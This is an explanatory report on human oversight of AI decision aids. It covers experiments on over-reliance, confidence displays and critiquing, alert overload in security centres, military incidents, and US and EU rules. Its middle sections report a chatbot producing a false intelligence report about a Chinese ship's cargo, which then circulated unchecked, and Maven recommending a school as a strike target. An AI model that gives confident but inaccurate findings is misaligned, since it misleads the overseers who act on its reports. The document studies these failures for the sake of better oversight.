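Under TADMUS, officers chose the order of their work. A designer can instead make people commit to an answer before they see the program's, or delay showing the program's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such measures cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. They suspected that people form a general impression of whether to follow the AI and rarely examine each explanation.

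Their 199 participants, all online workers, looked at photographs of meals. They had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave ranked suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestions immediately. For others, the researchers used one of three forcing devices: participants answered first and could then revise, clicked a button to see the suggestions, or waited 30 seconds for them. The results for identifying the ingredient were:

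| | No AI | Suggestions shown at once | Forcing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing devices reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people with a device still did much worse than people with no AI.

Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the devices also made people reject some correct advice. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the cases, and the averages imply that accuracy in the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test this difference, and it may be due to chance. Even if it is real, the devices could still be worth using for an analyst if following a wrong all-clear is much worse than rejecting a correct one.

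The benefit was also weaker for the whole decision, which included choosing the replacement: the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance. The devices helped people find the right answer mainly if they enjoyed demanding mental work, as measured by a short questionnaire. For the simpler task of identifying the ingredient, the gain was about the same whether or not people enjoyed such work.

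The experiment found no significant differences among the three devices, so it gives no reason to prefer judging first to waiting. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 400 reports would take an analyst three hours and 20 minutes. Judging first takes even longer, because the analyst has to make the whole assessment, and the program saves no time. But it leaves a record of what the analyst thought before seeing the program's output, which an agency needs to measure reliance. An agency could limit the extra time by requiring a first judgement only in a random fifth of cases and whenever the assessment may lead to an action that can't be undone.

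User ratings may lead developers to reject devices that help people catch the AI's errors. Participants who trusted the AI more and liked using the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A developer who chose the version with the highest ratings might therefore choose the one whose users miss the most errors.

### Showing how reliable the system is

Forcing devices slow down every case, even those where the program is almost certainly right. If analysts knew which cases were doubtful, they could save their effort for those, but they can't learn this from a single figure for overall reliability. Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew that their aid was right 93% of the time and still didn't follow it often enough. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, argue that people who know only the overall figure find it hard to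 decide whether to follow the advice in a particular case.

Suppose a program is right in 80% of cases overall. In clear weather, which accounts for two-thirds of the cases, it is right 95% of the time, but in cloud it is right only 50% of the time. An analyst working alone is right 70% of the time in any weather. If the analyst knows only the overall figure, the best policy is always to follow the program, which gives 80% accuracy. An analyst who knows both figures can follow the program in clear weather and ignore it in cloud:

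$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 95\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 70\% \approx 87\%$$

Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) note in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* that many failures of real systems are systematic. They studied the problem with 60 command-and-control teams, each made up of one person and two software agents.

McGuirl and Sarter studied pilots using a neural network that helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. One group knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other saw a continually updated display of its confidence and the recent trend. The second group's trust matched the network's performance better. These pilots also had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. This is evidence that the display made pilots' reliance more appropriate, rather than just reducing it. Reading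 the display also takes very little time.

Confidence displays don't always help. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, people did no better when the aid rated the strength of its evidence. People may also respond to displayed confidence that is unwarranted. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) had 41 people search for targets with an aid described as either an expert or a novice. Participants were more willing to go along with the expert aid when its confidence was high. If an enemy's decoys fool a program completely, it may report high confidence in a wrong assessment, and displaying that confidence would then increase over-reliance.

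Reliability can also differ between a program's outputs, which matters in combat identification, the subject of Wang, Jamieson and Hollands's (2009) *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Suppose a soldier's identification aid sends a signal and shows "friend" if the target's equipment answers and "unknown" if it doesn't. Among 80 friendly soldiers, 10% of whom have broken equipment, and 20 enemies, the aid would show "unknown" for 8 friends and all 20 enemies, so an "unknown" target has a 71% chance of being an enemy. With 95 friends and 5 enemies, the chance is about 34%. "Friend" is a safe reading in both cases, as long as no enemy has captured the equipment. A soldier therefore needs a separate reliability figure for each output, and a new one for "unknown" after moving to an area with a different share of enemies.

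### Software that criticises the analyst's answer

In a critiquing system, the analyst does the assessment and the program checks it. The program shows a message only when the analyst's work conflicts with its knowledge, for example when the analyst has ruled out an exercise without considering a report that is consistent with one. Ben-Bassat and Freedy included such warnings in their 1983 design for the US Army.

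In the best-known test, published in 1999, Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues asked hospital laboratory staff to identify antibodies in blood samples. Staff made fewer errors with the critiquing program than without it. They also did no worse on a case that the program's knowledge didn't fully cover, so there was no obvious increase in over-reliance. This is probably because staff had already worked through the evidence when a criticism appeared and could judge whether it was sound.

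The main drawback of critiquing is that the analyst still does all the work, so it improves quality but doesn't save labour. The program must also be good enough to do the whole assessment itself, as Ben-Bassat and Freedy pointed out. That requirement is much harder to meet when assessing an enemy's intentions than when analysing blood samples, where the rules are well established.

Critiquing can also lead to over-reliance, because analysts may take the absence of a message as approval. In the earlier example of 100 assessments, the analyst and the program disagreed in 45 cases and were both wrong in another 10. A critiquing program would display a message in each of the 45 disagreements, and 30 of those messages would be right. It would display no message for the 10 shared errors, and the analyst might feel more confident than before.

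### Practising with failures

People may check a program more carefully if they have seen it fail. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with help from a program that diagnosed faults. Some saw the program make wrong diagnoses during training, while the rest were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked more, though still not all, of the information needed to verify its advice. The experiment was too small to show reliably how many wrong diagnoses this training would stop people from accepting.

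Ordinary practice may not include enough failures. If a program is right 95% of the time, a trainee who works through 40 cases has about a 13% chance of seeing no errors at all:

$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

Trainers therefore need to insert errors into the practice cases, but too many would make trainees trust the program too little. In Dzindolet's experiments, students who saw an aid make mistakes came to distrust even a reliable one. A trainee who sees a program fail in half of the practice cases may learn to ignore it, so trainers should say how often it fails in normal use. They should also choose errors with a recognisable cause, such as an outdated database entry, so that trainees can learn when to check the program and not just to trust it less.

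Training takes staff away from their work. Johnston, Paris and Smith estimated in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that the Navy programme's full training would take about 12½ hours per team. They cut this to about 5½ hours for a planned test that combined training with the new display. Most of that time went on decision-making exercises and on simulated missions that the team replayed and discussed. Officers could pause a replay when an aircraft came within range and plan how they would handle it next time. This teaches officers to assess aircraft better, but it doesn't teach them how the display fails unless the trainers include faulty assessments.

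### Letting users correct the system

Analysts who find an error often want to fix it. The officers who tried the TADMUS display asked to be able to override its threat assessments and priority order. A correction can fix the current assessment and help engineers improve later ones. It may also change how people regard the system.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on this second effect. In the first, 107 online workers reviewed a simulated program that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Half only marked each result as right or wrong, and half also corrected mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The program was right 80% of the time throughout, although the researchers told some participants that it was learning from them.

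Compared with people who only marked the results, people who corrected the boxes thought the program had changed for the worse, probably because they spent more time on its mistakes and remembered them better. According to the abstract, giving feedback also lowered trust, but the trust ratings in this experiment didn't differ significantly. The lower trust appeared in the group's earlier study, which supplied part of the data. Whether participants believed the program was learning made no significant difference.

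The other two experiments used a program that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. Some participants could change the list of words that it had marked as most relevant, though relevance is partly a matter of opinion. Neither experiment, one with 144 online workers and the other with 94 students, found that feedback affected trust or perceived accuracy. Participants in every group, including those who gave no feedback, thought the program was getting more accurate, although it wasn't. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people were coming to accept its reasoning.

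None of the experiments measured reliance, because participants judged the program's answers instead of using them to make their own decisions. If corrections make errors more memorable, they could reduce over-reliance or cause under-reliance, and the results don't show which. The results do suggest that developers should show users the program's measured error rate before and after an update, because people's impressions of improvement can be wrong.

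Some corrections are also safer than others. If a ship's maximum range is wrong in the database, an analyst can look up the right one and everybody benefits. But if an analyst changes "attack" to "exercise" because an attack seems unlikely, and engineers retrain the program on that opinion, the program will learn to reproduce it. Its later agreement with the analyst would then add little evidence that the analyst was right.

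### When there are too many alerts

All of these measures assume that the analyst has time to look at the case. Analysts often lack that time in security operations centres, where staff watch an organisation's computer networks for attacks. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. It also cites estimates that up to 99% of alerts may be false.

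Checking 4,484 alerts a day at five minutes each would take about 374 hours, or 47 eight-hour shifts. A 30-second pause before each one would add 37 hours. If 99% are false, about 45 are real, and a team that ignored 67% at random would miss about 30 of them. Analysts don't choose at random, but they have to decide which alerts to skip without reading them properly. Skipping alerts for this reason is under-reliance caused by workload, and it can occur even if the analysts think well of the software.

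One remedy is to group alerts that come from the same event. Ten alerts about one stolen password become a single case, and the analyst is less likely to mistake them for ten separate pieces of evidence. Grouping loses little information, though mistakenly grouping alerts from separate attacks can hide one attack inside another.

Another remedy is to let software close routine alerts. Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels of automation, from fully manual to fully autonomous. The level depends on the task's complexity and risk and on how much trust it requires. They illustrate the scheme with a language-model assistant in a simulated network and report that it reduced analysts' workload. This demonstration is weak evidence about how often analysts on a real shift would accept the assistant's wrong decisions.

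When a program closes an alert, no person checks it, so mistakes can go unnoticed. Analysts who used to ignore two-thirds of the alerts now depend on the program to close the right ones. Managers can have someone review a random sample of the closed alerts, but this finds mistakes slowly when real attacks are rare. Suppose the program closes 3,000 alerts a day and three of them are real. A reviewer who checks 100 a day would find a real one about every ten days, by which time the program would have closed about 30.

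The reviewer can find mistakes sooner by concentrating on closed alerts that the program almost sent to an analyst, or on those that involve the most important machines. Security teams can also stage attacks on their own network. Because they know which alerts come from these attacks, they can measure how often the program wrongly closes one and how often an analyst dismisses one that the program sent on.

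## How has human review worked in real operations, and what do the rules require?

A security team that stages an attack on its own network knows what its analysts should have found, but outsiders learn about real military operations mostly from official inquiries, interviews and leaks, usually after something has gone wrong. These cases can't show how often human review fails, because the errors that reviewers catch are rarely reported. They do give some idea of what reviewers could see, how long they had and what they checked.

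### Three decisions made within minutes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The disaster led to the TADMUS programme. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In an earlier incident, which caused no deaths, Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre, judged on 26 September 1983 that a warning of US missile launches was false.

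| | *Vincennes* | Patriot and Tornado | Petrov |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | An aircraft climbing, with a civilian transponder code | An incoming missile | One missile launch, then four more |
| What people could see | Altitude as a number, without its trend | A track that gave no friendly reply | Launch warnings, rated highly reliable |
| Time available | About seven minutes from the airliner's take-off | About one minute | A few minutes |
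| What they checked | A flight timetable, and radio calls that got no answer | The track, against general criteria for missiles | Other operators, who had registered no missiles |
| What remains uncertain | Why several people misread the altitude | Why the Tornado's identification signal failed | How close the alarm came to starting a war |

The Aegis combat system on the *Vincennes* correctly tracked the airliner that the ship shot down, though people often cite the case as a warning about automation. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the aircraft for an F-14 fighter. Several of them reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the system's data showed it climbing. The Navy's inquiry blamed stress and the expectation of an attack. The crew would have done better to rely more on the system's data.

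In the Patriot cases the software was wrong and the operators followed it. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the crew's training hadn't focused on identifying false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust it. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms, nearly as many as the real missiles.

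Petrov had reasons to doubt the alarm that didn't come from the computer. He expected a real US attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he thought the warning system was still unreliable. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the alarm. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. But Petrov later told the BBC that the protocol required him to go by the computer's readings, and that he had never been sure he was right. A more obedient officer might have passed on the warning. Petrov's reasoning would also have led him to the wrong conclusion if the United States had begun a real attack with five missiles.

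A person with a different view of the situation can help when the crew at the screen is mistaken. In 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US fighters within about a minute and hit one. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning from outside the cruiser came from a legal officer in the same group of ships, who saw friendly markings on a contact that others had taken for an anti-ship missile. The warning came too late to save the first aircraft.

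### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, US commanders received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at a special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

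Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN's story relied on four anonymous sources. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them describe the boarding preparations, and one of those two and a third source say aircraft were already in the air. Just before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation.

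Accounts differ on who caught the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst, but according to CNN, the analyst wrote the report and officials found the error. The difference matters because an author rechecking their own work is a different safeguard from a reader checking the report against the evidence.

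It isn't clear how long the commanders had, or what prompted the officials to look again. The planned boarding of a Chinese ship would have been reason enough, since one of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". If the stakes did prompt the check, a similar error about a less important ship could easily have gone unnoticed. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before.

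Nobody has said publicly what the ship was carrying, and the military has given no account of its own. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, did not immediately respond to questions. This leaves at least three possible causes, each with a different remedy:

- The chatbot may have misread an entry in the manifest, which a person could have found by comparing the two.
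- It may have invented the link to nuclear weapons, in which case no passage in the evidence would have supported it.
- An intercepted message may have been misleading, in which case a citation to it would have looked sound.

The first use of AI produced the error, and the second made it harder to see. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers who see that format will probably assume that somebody has weighed the sources, as Directive 203 requires. The same analysis might have raised more doubts if it had appeared as a chatbot's answer on a screen.

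Several people could have stopped the operation, but a chain of reviewers is only as good as the evidence that each one examines. Suppose three people review such a report, and each has a 50% chance of catching the error by examining the manifest independently. The chance that all three miss it is

$$0.5^3 = 12.5\%.$$

If only the first reviewer examines the manifest and the other two read and sign the finished report, the chance stays at 50%, so the second and third reviews add almost no protection.

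Keating regards the episode as a textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, though nobody has described how much the analyst checked. It is less clearly true of the commanders, who don't seem to have known that the report came from a chatbot. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work, and training them to be wary of AI wouldn't have helped unless the report had disclosed that AI was used.

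Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the sources. An analyst who misreads a manifest unaided can show a colleague the line they relied on, but an analyst using a chatbot may not know which line or intercept led to the answer.

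### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and most of those killed were children. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. A later UN mission counted 157 and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

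The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the base, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. US databases reportedly still listed the site as a military facility in 2026, so the entry was about ten years out of date.

The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. If that recommendation came from the old database entry, the software may have worked as its engineers intended and still produced a disastrous result.

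The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators had found two central failures: a missed note from an intelligence analyst, and computer systems that didn't exchange information. In this account, a person had done the check and may have noticed the problem, but the result never reached the people who needed it.

The public record doesn't show what the officers who approved the strike saw on their screens, or how long they spent on this target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That is about one every 86 seconds, but review time can't be inferred from this rate because militaries prepare many targets long before a war. Staff had had roughly a decade to notice the wall, so time pressure can't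 explain why the entry was still wrong, though it may explain why nobody rechecked the site that day.

Pressure for speed can still reduce review to a formality. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas members, even though it was wrong in up to 10% of cases. According to *+972*, some soldiers spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military disputes this account and says its analysts verify targets independently.

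### What the Minab reports rest on

Many articles blame outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI for the Minab strike, but they have few independent sources. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, takes its main findings from a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, which the Pentagon has not released. They also mentioned outdated satellite images and staff cuts. These officials may well be right, but the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI, despite the newsletter's headline.

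Other accounts lead back to the same reporting. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's work, and Keating links to the same Bloomberg article about changes to Maven. In September three senior Democratic senators asked for inspector general investigations into the ship report and the Minab strike. Their letter cited public reports, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Counting all of these as separate confirmations would repeat the mistake of an analyst who counts one account of the blood supplies twice. The Los Angeles Times did its own reporting, but its account also concerns what investigators found, so it may depend on the same review.

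Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). This may be consistent with the other accounts, because if the military supplied a wrong entry, the fault lay first in the database. But a company that sells targeting software could reasonably be expected to make it flag a ten-year-old entry, so the denial leaves open whether a better design would have prevented the strike.

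The US military has not formally accepted responsibility either, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision. That seems likely, but an officer who approved a target labelled as a naval facility, with no sign of the analyst's note, would have had no realistic chance of catching the error.

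### More AI to check the intelligence

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir reportedly made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that the system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. The military has also added more public information and tightened its procedures for updating old targets before a strike.

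An AI check could help if it uses evidence that the original entry left out, such as recent images of a playground. If it mainly rereads the database, it will tend to repeat the database's errors. Suppose a list has 1,000 planned targets, ten of which are really in civilian use. A check with good independent evidence flags eight of the ten, and also flags 5% of the genuine military targets:

| | Civilian use | Military use | Total |
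|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 940 | 942 |

Analysts can now study 58 flagged targets closely instead of skimming 1,000, which is a large gain. But most of the flags are false, as with warnings of rare attacks, and staff may treat unflagged targets as cleared, including the two schools or clinics that the check missed.

Another weakness of the new arrangement is that Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. If an analyst removes a school from one target list and nobody corrects the database, the school may return on the next list. But if Maven could rewrite the database, a wrong correction could spread to every system that uses it. Giving a named person a deadline to resolve each flag would probably be safer than either approach.

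### Did Maven reduce harm in Somalia?

Supporters of such systems argue that they can protect civilians. Larry Lewis, who has studied US civilian-casualty incidents in Afghanistan, argues that misidentification was one of their main causes and that AI could help soldiers recognise civilians in time. This is plausible, but evidence that a system can recognise civilians doesn't establish that fewer of them die once an army uses it.

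*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, examines Somalia, one of the first places where the US military used Maven. Citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi dates Maven's arrival at a US base there to December 2017. He concludes that civilian harm increased after the introduction of AI and finds no evidence that AI reduced it.

The increase is hard to attribute to Maven because US policy had changed shortly before. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. US strikes in Yemen and Somalia also more than tripled, to at least 161 in Trump's first year, according to Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

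More strikes can mean more deaths even if each strike becomes safer. Suppose 15 strikes a year kill 6 civilians, and after a new system arrives, 45 strikes a year kill 12. Deaths have doubled, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.40 to 0.27. Looser rules could also raise deaths per strike and hide a real improvement in identification. And if the system makes targets easier to find, it may cause some of the extra strikes, so dividing by the number of strikes would hide part of its effect.

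The casualty figures are also disputed. US Africa Command once claimed that more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, Amnesty International alleged on the same day that five of the strikes had killed 14 civilians. The Intercept cites experts who think the looser standards also led the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. If so, official figures would understate any increase in civilian deaths.

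Shabibi's analysis is therefore a fair answer to the claim that Maven has a record of protecting civilians, but weak evidence that Maven caused the extra harm. A better test would compare Somalia with a country where the rules changed at the same time but Maven arrived later, or compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that didn't. Researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven, but the US military keeps much of that information secret. Shabibi notes that even the number of Maven-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

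Shabibi describes a case from the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. There was a vehicle, so the detection at level 1 of the data-fusion model was correct. If the survivor's account is true, the error was at level 2, in judging what the vehicle was doing there.

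### What US policy asks of the human

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (reissued in January 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve every shot. Operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see the system's status and know how to switch functions on and off. Senior officials must review many weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves, before development and again before use.

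The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find, identify and prioritise potential targets, provided the operator keeps control of the selection. The directive therefore permits ranked lists of targets and leaves it to the operator to deal with how the ranking influences the selection.

The directive is of little help in the two 2026 cases, because it mainly concerns control over weapons and both failures began earlier, in the assessment. The chatbot that misidentified the cargo wasn't a weapon. A Tomahawk flying to a location that officers have approved would satisfy the requirement for human selection, even if their information was ten years old.

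The law of war applies more directly to Minab. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions. It is difficult to decide what counts as feasible. A commander with 1,000 targets may not be able to have staff recheck them all in a day, but the commander also had a say in how many to strike that day.

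Other Pentagon principles require AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel to exercise appropriate judgement over their use. But according to Schuler, CNN found that organisations use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. Use is spreading fast. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI Acceleration Strategy for an "AI-first" military, and a memo quoted by CNN promised to give three million personnel access to leading models.

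Maven became a "program of record" in March, which gives it long-term status in the Pentagon's plans. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. It also points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Airlines and hospitals often suspend equipment after a serious accident until they know the cause. A military at war would find that harder, but it could suspend one use of the system, such as recommending targets from entries that nobody has updated for years.

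The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement concerns the final decision, and a president could still base that decision on a false warning that AI helped produce.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has more detailed requirements. Article 14 obliges developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the person in charge must be able to:

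- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in policing and border control. This precaution is useful, but two people who study the same set of similar faces may well choose the same wrong one.

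The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14, which sets the strictest rules on human review, therefore wouldn't apply to a European version of Maven or to an analyst's chatbot at a defence intelligence agency. If a civilian police force also used the same software in a high-risk role, that use would fall under the Act.

Even for civilian uses, Article 14 will take effect later than first planned. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as policing and migration control, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

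Article 14 also does not guarantee that people who can oversee a system will oversee it well. A developer can warn users about automation bias and add an override button, but neither ensures that users will recognise a wrong output. The people who judged coloured dots could overrule their aid but still used it poorly.

### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that a person be able to overrule the machine, and some called for "meaningful" oversight supported by training or explanations. Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies require. They follow wrong outputs and overrule right ones, and explanations don't reliably help.

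His second argument is that the promise of oversight makes a doubtful system easier to adopt, because the agency can say that a person checks it. When the review fails and something goes wrong, the person at the screen takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the damage as the front of a car does in a crash. The analyst in the ship case made a serious mistake and could easily end up in this position, but senior officials had encouraged wide use of chatbots without a common standard for checking them.

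Green opposes handing the decisions to machines. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives should then review and approve the case. At present, critics usually have to show that a reviewer has failed, so the proposal would shift the burden of proof to the agency.

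His view of human ability may be too pessimistic, since the Allegheny call workers caught many scores that were too low and Petrov rejected a false alarm. Both had information from outside the system, though, so the examples suggest only that people can oversee a system under favourable conditions, not that a rule requiring oversight will create those conditions.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs enough power to affect the outcome, suitable access to information about the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The commanders in the ship case had the power to stop the operation and presumably wanted to avoid boarding the wrong ship, but they lacked the information until the last moment. A rule based on these conditions could require that a reviewer see the underlying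 manifest, which would be easier to verify than whether their oversight was "meaningful".

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, accepts much of Green's diagnosis. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he argues that overseers themselves need institutional checks, such as a duty to justify decisions, limited terms, collective decisions and outside review. These checks could avoid relying on one tired person as the only safeguard. But collective review takes time, and in the ship case several people handled the report before anyone checked the evidence behind it.

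In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person may be included in an automated process for reasons other than correcting errors, such as to slow the process down, explain a decision to those it affects or take responsibility for it. A person who rarely spots a wrong output may still do these things well. However, a rule requiring human involvement should state which purpose the person serves. If an officer's role is to take responsibility for a strike, the public shouldn't assume that the officer will also catch an outdated database entry.

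Green's proposal would be hard to apply to military intelligence, where public review could reveal what a system detects. A legislature's intelligence committee or an inspector general could review the evidence in secret instead. Either could ask for the results of exercises in which trained analysts use the real tool under normal time pressure, with some false outputs mixed in. For a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports, an exercise could include a harmless ship with an ambiguous manifest, and examiners could count how many analysts and commanders opened the manifest before acting.
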